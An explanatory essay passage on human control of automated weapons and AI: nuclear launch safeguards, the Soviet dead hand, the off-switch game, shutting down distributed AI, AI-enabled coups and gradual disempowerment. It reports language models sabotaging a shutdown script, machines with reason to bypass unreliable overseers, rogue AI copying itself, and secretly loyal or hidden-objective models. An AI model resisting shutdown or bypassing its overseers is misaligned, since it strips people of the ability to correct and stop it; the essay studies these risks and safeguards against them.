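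Automated forces may also be easier to restrain than crewed ones. A human crew under threat may shoot first out of fear for their lives, but a government can order an uncrewed ship never to fire first, because nobody on board would die if it were sunk. The government can also limit how many shots a ship may take before a person has to authorise more, which would slow an exchange even if the other side had no such rule. Both limits are simple enough to enforce without relying on the machine to judge the enemy's intentions. The drawback of never firing first is that an opponent who does will sink some of the ships. A navy could accept those losses more easily if the ships were cheap. The rule would be much harder to accept for ships that escort a crewed aircraft carrier, where waiting for the first hit could kill thousands of people.

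## Physical locks, keys and off-switches

Like a cap on a ship's shots, a physical barrier can hold even if software is wrong about the enemy. A missile that needs a code to launch stays in its silo without one, whatever a warning system reports. Nuclear weapons have the most elaborate barriers of this kind. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president has authorised it and never at any other time. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The two requirements conflict because any lock that can prevent an unauthorised launch can also block one the president has ordered.

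### From the president to the launch crew

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen if satellites reported a Russian attack and the president decided to retaliate. A military aide always stays near the president with a briefcase called the "football", which holds a book of prepared strike options and equipment for reaching the Pentagon's command centre. The president chooses an option and confirms their identity with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". The card only assures the officers at the other end that they are talking to the president, and does not unlock any weapon.

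The command centre then sends the crews a message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles. Each crew takes a sealed card from a safe and compares it with the message. If the codes match, the crew enters the plan, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys at the set time. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and each crew's keys count as a vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would fire even if three crews refused.

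Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command who had served in a missile launch crew, gives a timeline for these steps in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). In it, the president gives the order 17 minutes after the Russian launch, and the first American missiles leave their silos at minute 22. Nobody can recall or disarm them after that.

### What each barrier stops

By one account, American inspectors visiting an allied airfield around 1960 found a plane loaded with nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. A single 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine had the job of keeping control of the weapons. He planned to shoot the pilot if the plane started to leave without permission, but Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, advised shooting the bomb instead.

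A permissive action link is a device in or on a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A related safeguard on missiles in silos and submarines prevents the crew from launching without a code from outside.

The two-person rule requires anyone handling the weapons to work with at least one other person, and each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys in missile launch centres are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed.

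Modern warheads also have switches called stronglinks, which isolate the parts needed for detonation. One of them responds only to a particular pattern of electrical pulses, which stands for human intent. The Department of Defense does not allow designers to store that pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it.

| Barrier | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| President's identity code | An order from an impostor | A real president's order based on a false warning |
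| Unlock code sent with the order | A launch by a crew without orders | A launch that the command centre orders by mistake, with valid codes |
| Permissive action link | Use by a thief, a rogue officer or an ally | Use by anyone who has the code |
| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | Two people who conspire, or who obey the same mistaken order |
| Stronglink | Detonation by fire, lightning or stray current | A signal that someone enters deliberately |

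A code protects a weapon only from people who do not know it. Blair (2015) writes that until 1977 the code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The crews knew this, and their checklist included confirming that the dials were still at zero. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. In response, Blair cites the 1973 technical manual, which gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes removing the code from the launch centres. On this evidence, Blair's account is much more convincing. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) does correct one detail, since the code was a control on the launch system and not a permissive action link.

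The Air Force changed the code to save money. It planned to employ fewer crews, have them work more often, and compensate by letting one officer nap on duty. Officers had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the two-person rule. With one officer asleep, the two could no longer reliably check each other, so the command made it impossible for crews to launch without a code from outside.

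None of these barriers would stop a mistaken order from the president. If Brzezinski had telephoned Carter about the 2,200 missiles that did not exist, and Carter had ordered retaliation, every code would have been genuine. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, gives its purpose as preventing unintended or unauthorised detonation and deliberate unauthorised use. A president acting on a false warning is still authorised to order a launch, so the locks were never meant to prevent it. The president, who can order the use of every warhead, is also not subject to the two-person rule that applies to a technician handling one.

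Requiring a second person to agree to the president's order would guard against some mistaken orders, but during an attack it would use up minutes that the president may not have. Knight-Boyle notes that this time pressure is absent when the president wants to strike first, and that the command centre could then stop to ask questions.

How well the locks protect against AI errors therefore depends on where the AI is used. A program that only interprets radar data cannot launch anything, because it has no codes and cannot turn a key. But if its output convinces the president that an attack is coming, the codes go out with the order and every lock opens as designed. Software that could compose and send valid launch messages itself would be even more dangerous. People make mistakes at that step too. Blair knows of an exercise in which US Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order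 as a real one.

### Perimeter

If crews cannot launch without orders and codes from their superiors, an enemy might escape retaliation by killing everyone who could send those orders and codes. The United States keeps airborne command posts for this reason, and some of them can launch land-based missiles. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which became known as the Dead Hand.

On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993) revealed in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that it was a rehearsal for retaliation after the death of the Soviet leadership. In his account, the retaliation system could launch thousands of warheads automatically.

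Later accounts include a human decision. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, described it as a series of conditions. In a crisis, a senior official first had to switch it on. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked its link to the General Staff. If the link worked and no further sign of attack came for probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone who could order retaliation was still alive. If the link was dead, the authority to launch passed to the officers in a deep bunker. They could send up command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

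West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Yarynich visited these bunkers in the early 1980s, and that a handful of duty officers there might have had to make the decision. Engadget's *Hitting the Books* likewise says that a low-ranking officer in the bunker would decide. But former Soviet officials contradicted one another in interviews for the American study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). One general described a fully automatic launch, while another said that the leadership had rejected automatic triggers as too dangerous. By 2007 Blair was calling the system semi-automatic. On the whole, the evidence favours a human decision in the bunker, although much of it comes from the memories of people who worked in secret.

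It is unclear how much say those officers would have had in practice. They would have known that the sensors had registered an explosion and that Moscow was not answering, and they would have had no superior to ask. Under Perimeter, silence from above was a reason to transfer authority, whereas an American missile crew that hears nothing cannot launch.

Yarynich saw Perimeter as a protection against hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leader died. This argument is serious because the system removes the deadline that makes a false alarm so dangerous. But Perimeter can itself raise a false alarm, which a RAND report hosted by Russia Matters lists among three routes to a mistaken launch.

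Yarynich thought it absurd to keep Perimeter secret, since it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. Russian Defense Policy quotes Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, as saying that the system still exists and that Russia has improved it. He adds that it could launch only the missiles that survived a first strike.

### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the United States may need an automatic system of its own. Hypersonic cruise missiles might arrive in six minutes instead of 30, and stealthy cruise missiles might not appear on radar. An attack could destroy the command system before the president decided how to respond. They therefore suggest that the president choose responses beforehand. An AI system would detect an attack, select one of those responses, and direct the forces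 to carry it out. They point out that this goes further than Perimeter, because the machine would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

Lowther and McGiffin also discuss three alternatives. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin see serious drawbacks in each, and in AI as well. They note that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it over and over, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They say their main concern is the shrinking time to decide, and the choice of remedy matters less to them.

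Critics reacted quickly. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, compared the idea to the Soviet system and called it giving AI control of the launch button. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied more fully, disputing the threat itself. O’Brien argues that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives more warning. Russia's nuclear torpedo cannot reach the headquarters of US nuclear forces in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a real danger, but the United States has lived with it for decades.

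O'Brien's argument is stronger on time than on information. A glide vehicle can change course, and Knight-Boyle expects that warning teams probably couldn't predict its target. The president might then have more time but know less about what the missiles would hit.

O'Brien's best argument is that an automatic system would rely on data that an enemy can interfere with. Before a war, an enemy has every reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it will attack the sensors and communications. In Go, by contrast, both players can always see where every piece is. An automatic system would have to decide whether a dead sensor meant an attack or a fault. A system designed to tolerate lost data might miss the surprise attack it was built for, while a more sensitive one might start a war over a fault.

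O'Brien accepts the use of AI for warning. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. With software that linked them sooner, Kennedy's advisers could have learned about the warheads while they were still planning an invasion.

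Lowther and McGiffin are right that destroying the command system could prevent retaliation even if missile submarines at sea survived, because their crews cannot launch without a code from outside. But that is a reason to protect the people and equipment that send the code, and O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, backup communications and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. O'Brien also suggests giving submarine captains sealed instructions for use if the government no longer exists, as Britain does. A captain with these instructions could still listen for signs that the government had survived.

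Speed also matters less than the proposal assumes, because US forces can withstand a first attack, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* points out. US policy still keeps a human in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons.

### A machine that lets people stop it

A missile without its code does nothing, but an AI system that is already running continues until someone stops it. It might also resist being stopped if stopping would prevent it from achieving its aim. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) examines when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off-switch.

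In their model, a machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Switching off is worth 0. A person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and otherwise switches the machine off, so that the outcome is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. On average:

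value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do alone, by acting if it expects a good result on average and switching itself off otherwise. Deferring to the person can never do worse, because the person makes the better choice in each case, while the machine has to make one choice for all cases.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 60 percent to U = +10 and 40 percent to U = −20. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, since the person allows the good act and stops the bad one. If the machine were certain that U was +10, it would expect 10 either way, so its incentive to defer comes entirely from its uncertainty.

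The result also depends on the person. If the person allows every good act but stops only a share q of the bad ones in time, deferring is worth 6 − 8(1 − q).

| Bad acts stopped in time | Value of deferring |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Half | 2 |
| A quarter | 0 |
| None | −2 |

If the person never stops a bad act in time, deferring to them is worth no more than acting. If they stop fewer than a quarter of bad acts in time, the machine would do better to switch itself off than to defer. Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions they received. A person who did equally badly here would reduce the value of deferring to about 0.7.

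A person who stops too many good acts can also give the machine a reason to bypass them. Suppose a more capable machine estimates that an act has a 90 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −20, so acting is worth 7 on average. If the person stops every bad act but also a quarter of the good ones, deferring is worth only 6.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that a machine needs to be more uncertain to have a reason to defer to a less reliable person.

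The model assumes that the machine's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences and that it is uncertain only about what those are. It also assumes that waiting has no drawback, that the switch works, and that the machine can learn something about U from the person's choice. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that the incentive can disappear if the designers make a mistake, such as giving the machine a set of possible values that leaves out the true one. The machine may then become confident in a wrong answer and treat an order to stop as the person's error. This is a serious weakness, because people need an off-switch most when the designers have made a mistake.

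Designers would also have to build this kind of uncertainty into a system, and today's language models do not reliably behave as if they had it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the script, sometimes even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The experiment took place in a test environment and used models that newer ones have since replaced, but its results are still a good reason to put the off-switch where the AI system cannot reach it.

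### Switching off AI in many places

An off-switch for a single computer can be as simple as a power cable. A large AI service may run in many data centres, and its operators often set up the others to take over when one fails. Shutting down one centre may then do little more than move its work to the others. Suppose copies run in 20 data centres and staff have a 95 percent chance of shutting down each one in time. If the failures are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 is only 36 percent.

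Chin and colleagues describe how an intervention can fail even after people have noticed the problem and decided what to do. Nothing may happen when they act, or they may act at the wrong time or in the wrong place. They would be acting in the wrong place if they cut the power to only one of 20 data centres, and too late if they cut it to all 20 after the system had sent its orders to a fleet of drones.

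A service is much easier to stop when one company controls every copy and can withdraw access. The hardest case is an AI system that has copied itself onto computers around the world outside anyone's control. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts: high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system. Vermeer concluded that the existing options might well not work. The first two would also harm huge numbers of people who depend on the same electronics and networks.

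Even an off-switch that works perfectly can do too much harm to use. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many of the computers stayed down until someone repaired them by hand. That was an accident with ordinary software, but deliberately shutting down an AI system that hospitals and airlines relied on could do similar damage.

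The off-switch game leaves this out by making shutdown worth 0. Suppose instead that shutdown is worth −5, in the example where acting is worth −2. The person still stops the bad act, because losing 5 is better than losing 20, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If shutdown is worth −25, the person does better to let the bad act happen. The switch still works, but the person has no good reason to use it, so deferring is worth −2.

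One remedy is to make the AI system stop by default, as a nuclear missile does. It could run on a permission that expired every hour unless a person renewed it. This would suit a swarm of armed drones better than the software that runs a hospital's intensive-care unit, where one missed renewal could kill a patient. The hospital would do better to reduce the harm from a shutdown by keeping paper records, simpler backup equipment and staff who practise working without the software. In the example, reducing that harm from 25 to 5 raises the value of deferring from −2 to 4 without any change to the AI system.

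## Whether those who give orders still need people to carry them out

If a hospital's staff can run it without its software, the software can be switched off. Staff can also refuse to work, which gives them some power over the people in charge. Soldiers have similar power over a government. A president can order an army into the capital, but the army won't move until officers pass on the order, mechanics fuel the trucks and soldiers climb aboard. None of them has a formal say over the president's decision, but together they may be able to stop it from being carried out.

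Whether it is good that orders need people to carry them out depends on who is giving the orders and why. Chin and colleagues argue that people control an outcome only if the parts of the system they rely on have goals close enough to their own. When a ruler wants to fire on demonstrators, soldiers who might refuse weaken that control, but they may also be the demonstrators' last protection.

### How many people an order needs

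Suppose each person who receives an unlawful order has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and each decides independently. The order fails if anyone indispensable refuses.

| Indispensable people | Chance that all of them comply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Even slight reluctance can stop an order that needs every one of many people to comply, but few orders need everyone. If a ruler has 100 soldiers and needs any 50, the order will be carried out even when 5 percent refuse. Similarly, a missile squadron can launch even if three of its five crews refuse. Soldiers also watch one another, so one refusal may lead many others to refuse, or none.

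Suppose copies of a single AI system replace the 100 indispensable people, and the system also has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If all the copies respond alike, the chance that the order goes through rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent. It rises because one decision replaces a hundred separate ones, even though the system is no more obedient than the average person it replaced.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

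Two Soviet officers are the usual examples of people who may have kept a mistake from starting a nuclear war. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars showed nothing, although real missiles would still have been beyond their range. He said he had been far from certain. The system had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

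Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it to others, who would decide on a response. He had no button to press, although popular accounts sometimes describe him as the man who refused to press it. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because the leadership would have required confirmation from several systems. This is a fair correction, but Petrov's report still mattered. A confident warning would have reached leaders who had only minutes to act and seriously feared an American attack, though nobody can know what they would have done.

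In practice, Petrov had a say over what his superiors believed. This depended partly on who he was. By his own account, he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey. Software that sent its assessment straight to the general staff would have removed his power without changing anyone's formal authority. Better software might also have recognised that sunlight had caused the alarm. If the attack had been real, Petrov's doubts would have delayed a correct warning.

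Vasily Arkhipov's story is less certain. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped practice charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer wanted to fire, the rules required three officers to agree, and Arkhipov alone refused.

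Vadim Orlov, the main witness, told it differently. He led a radio-intelligence team on board and recalled decades later that Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. According to Orlov, Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and decided to surface. Orlov did not mention a vote or a lone dissenter. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. In 1997, Arkhipov described a dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns, which a captain could easily have mistaken for an attack.

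Savitsky commanded the submarine. By most accounts he needed Moscow's permission to use the nuclear torpedo, though he could probably have fired it without a code from outside. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and equal to Savitsky in rank. If he prevented a launch, he most likely did so through his influence on the captain rather than by casting a veto.

### When soldiers refuse

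Refusals have also decided political crises. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and prepared to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at attacking through a crowd of civilians, other units held back, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

But refusal can fail if the ruler finds someone else. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against demonstrators in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, the army went in anyway, and soldiers killed hundreds of people at least. Even a refusal that does not stop an order can alert other people who have the power to respond. When President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor in October 1973, the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out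 the order, but the next official in line complied. The departures caused a public outcry. Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned ten months later.

People also comply with terrible orders more often than one might hope. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to shoot the Jewish inhabitants of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted at once, but others dropped out during the killing.

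There is broader evidence that the loyalty of security forces matters. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They attribute part of the difference to soldiers and police changing sides. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because soldiers may also abandon a government that is already losing.

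A coup can succeed with very few active participants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 who did so in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only 10 in Ghana in 1981. Small groups win because the rest of the army does not stop them. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable, so that other soldiers see no point in resisting. In established democracies, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, which makes that impression very hard to create.

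### A coup without soldiers

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without persuading soldiers to help. They assume AI systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that no AI system available when they wrote came close to this.

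They estimate that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 for 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) systems with the abilities of a skilled person. Even one million would outnumber most armies. But these systems would exist only as software, so they would need drones or robots to occupy a parliament.

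Plotters would then need control of this workforce, which they might gain in three ways. AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an army under pressure from a rival hurries to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. Systems could also be secretly loyal. A company's chief executive might have AI researchers build this loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on until it reached the army's weapons. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan and hack.

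The plotters would then need enough force to take power and keep others from intervening. They could use the army's machines, either through the loyalties built into them or by hacking them. They could also build a force in secret. Raising a private army today takes many workers over a long period, any of whom might report it, but automated factories would not need those workers.

Automation could also help a coup that still uses soldiers. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who hacked it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded. During the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, officers could see the crowd and talk to hesitant colleagues. Officers who learned about events only through a compromised system might each conclude that they alone had doubts.

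The argument is strongest where it requires only partial automation. An army could employ hundreds of thousands of people and still be vulnerable to a coup if one person controlled enough machines to hold the capital for a few days. But those people could fight back, cut power and fuel, or refuse to recognise the new government. Davidson and colleagues answer that AI workers could make strikes ineffective, though that would require much more automation than seizing a few buildings. Such a coup might therefore become possible well before its leaders could govern without anyone's cooperation.

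### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that would restore the need for several people to agree. The table matches their main proposals to the routes they describe.

| Route to power | People the plotters could do without | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one leader | Soldiers willing to follow the leader | Spread control so that no one person commands enough machines for a coup |
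| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Supporters inside the army | Audit the systems and use AI from several independent developers |
| Plotters hack military AI | Officers with access to the weapons | Use the best AI to secure military systems before putting them into service |
| Plotters build a force in secret | Workers who might report it | Require government oversight of weapons development |

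Some of these safeguards would work only if implemented carefully. Buying weapons from five manufacturers offers little protection if all five used the same company's AI to design them. Auditors also need enough access to detect hidden objectives. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers hid an objective in a model and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not.

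The most difficult proposal is that military AI should refuse unlawful orders, as a soldier should. Such a system would have to judge what is lawful, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which the president and the courts disagree. It would also have less information about the situation than a human officer, and plotters could feed it false news or search for a legal argument that would make it comply. A system that obeyed every order would avoid these difficulties but would provide no check on unlawful ones.

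Designers could let a weapon refuse an order to fire on a crowd but still require it to obey every order to stop or switch off, so that refusing to act would not mean resisting control. A wrongful refusal could still lose a battle, so an army might let weapons refuse only orders to use force at home. Requiring several officials to approve an order would also be easier at home than in air defence, because a government can nearly always take a few minutes to consult a second person before sending armed machines into its own capital.

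A leader who wants absolute power could try to remove all these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but say that many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. They add that a government cannot change a supplier's terms alone, and that other powerful people would have reasons to resist. Removing a safeguard would also warn people outside the leader's circle, much as the resignations of 1973 did, if they knew the safeguard had existed.

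### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose the same hold over their institutions without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people both because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because institutions cannot function without people's labour, taxes and cooperation. They think the second reason, though less visible, may matter more.

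In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because they have wages to spend. Even dictators need people to staff the police, and governments in general have needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

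The argument then proceeds in steps, none of which requires a conspiracy or an AI that seeks power. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more work, so companies and governments use it. Income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and perhaps eventually to activities that no person directs. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they lose a reason to keep citizens productive and content. Automated policing makes protest less effective. Companies that profit spend some of the money to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the change.

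Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but no longer determine society's direction. Elections continue, but politicians depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens would then keep their formal say but have less actual influence, like an officer who approves targets without being able to assess them. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

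The best evidence for the argument comes from political scientists' finding that governments tend to be less accountable when they live on oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. But Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Retired people are another counterexample. Most no longer work and many pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. A defender of the argument could reply that the retired have children who work, and that human officials still count the votes and enforce the results. That is plausible, but it means the danger depends on AI replacing the people who uphold the rules, not only workers in general.

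The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stopped while people were still better at much of the work, institutions would continue to need them.

### Why one organisation's delegation presses its rivals

Even if nobody wants this outcome, competition can make it difficult for organisations to avoid it by keeping people in charge. Suppose each of two banks can either have employees review every loan decision or leave the decisions to software. The invented figures show one bank's annual profit in millions.

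| | Rival keeps human review | Rival relies on software |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps human review | 10 | 4 |
| Bank relies on software | 14 | 8 |

A bank that answers in a minute takes customers from one that needs two days, so each bank earns more by relying on software, whatever the other does. When both do so, each earns 8 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had kept their reviewers. The managers of both banks may therefore abandon human review even if they prefer it.

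Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures in the same direction. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while every new employee needs years of training. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Once young people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it. This makes delegation hard to reverse, because a bank that later wanted its reviewers back might find that nobody had learned the job.

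The pressure to delegate is strong, but whether it prevails depends on who pays for mistakes. If a court or regulator made each bank pay an average of 5 million a year for the harm caused by unreviewed decisions, relying on software would earn 9 million instead of 14 million in one case, and 3 million instead of 8 million in the other. Keeping human review would still earn 10 million and 4 million, making it the better choice in both cases.

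Armies face a similar choice, but no court can impose such a cost on both sides. A general who insists on human approval may lose to one who does not, a worry that also appears in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. The pressure to automate would be weaker if autonomy made an army less effective, as Patriot's automatic mode arguably did in 2003. An army that copies a rival's automation without knowing how well it works may give up control for no advantage.

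### Whether people will hand over that much power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that capable AI will gain power this easily. Their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology" compares it to electricity, which changed the world over decades. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, not when companies develop it, so people have many opportunities to shape what happens. Many of the limits on an AI system also lie outside it, in laws, institutions and physical access, so the system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. *AI normal technology* (2025), a blog post about their views, quotes the underlying idea that power belongs to a system together with its environment, and that people control the environment.

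*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that presidents are powerful because many others accept their authority and cooperate with them, not because they reason better than everyone else. A brilliant AI system without authority would be like a brilliant adviser whom nobody has to obey.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that institutions change slowly. Companies have to build products from AI models, people have to learn to use them, and organisations' procedures, and sometimes laws, have to change. In 2024, about 12 percent of American doctors in one survey reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Doctors who hand their decisions to a machine risk malpractice suits and the loss of their licences, so some professions already have a penalty like the one on the banks.

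These are good reasons to doubt that power will pass to AI automatically. They are a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who claim that people will give AI power themselves, one sensible decision at a time, because their rivals are doing so. People collectively control the environment, but the bank's manager controls only one bank. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that AI leads to arms races with little benefit to society.

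Slow adoption does give legislators time to notice what is happening and change the incentives, but how much time is disputed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years. It argues that the resulting systems would be so capable that present judgements about what AI cannot do would be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that outside limits would still hold, but concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI does learn to improve itself.

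Slow adoption is also less reassuring about coups. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational change. They are discussing misuse such as cyberattacks, but the point applies to some of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. An army that is slow to buy autonomous weapons leaves fewer machines for a leader to command or for plotters to hack, but this would not stop a company from secretly building its own.

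The two camps agree on more than their predictions suggest. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, states that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. It also states that if AI able to do virtually everything the best people can do arrived within a decade, it would not be a normal technology. The two camps' agreement on what to do now matters more here than their disagreement about dates, but it does not bind the competing companies and armies.

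### How much people had handed over by 2026

The economic evidence from the first half of 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In May, they discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who noted that US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. A society like that still depends heavily on people's work.

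The same month, Google reported that a few dozen AI agents had built a simple operating system for $916.92 without corrections from a person during the final run. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the instructions were many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code or explained exactly what it counted as human intervention. They still counted the project as part of mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. An organisation may still hesitate to rely on such agents. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards science AI agent reliability* (2026) describes work by Kapoor, Narayanan and others who want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

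Employment figures may not show a transfer of authority, however. A bank could keep all its loan officers while they approve whatever the software recommends, and the figures would stay the same. In military targeting, staff numbers did fall. With Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps needed only a small fraction of the targeting staff used in 2003. Those who remained had no new formal authority, but far fewer people were in a position to object to an order. This is the military evidence that best supports what Kulveit and colleagues fear, though it concerns one function of one army.

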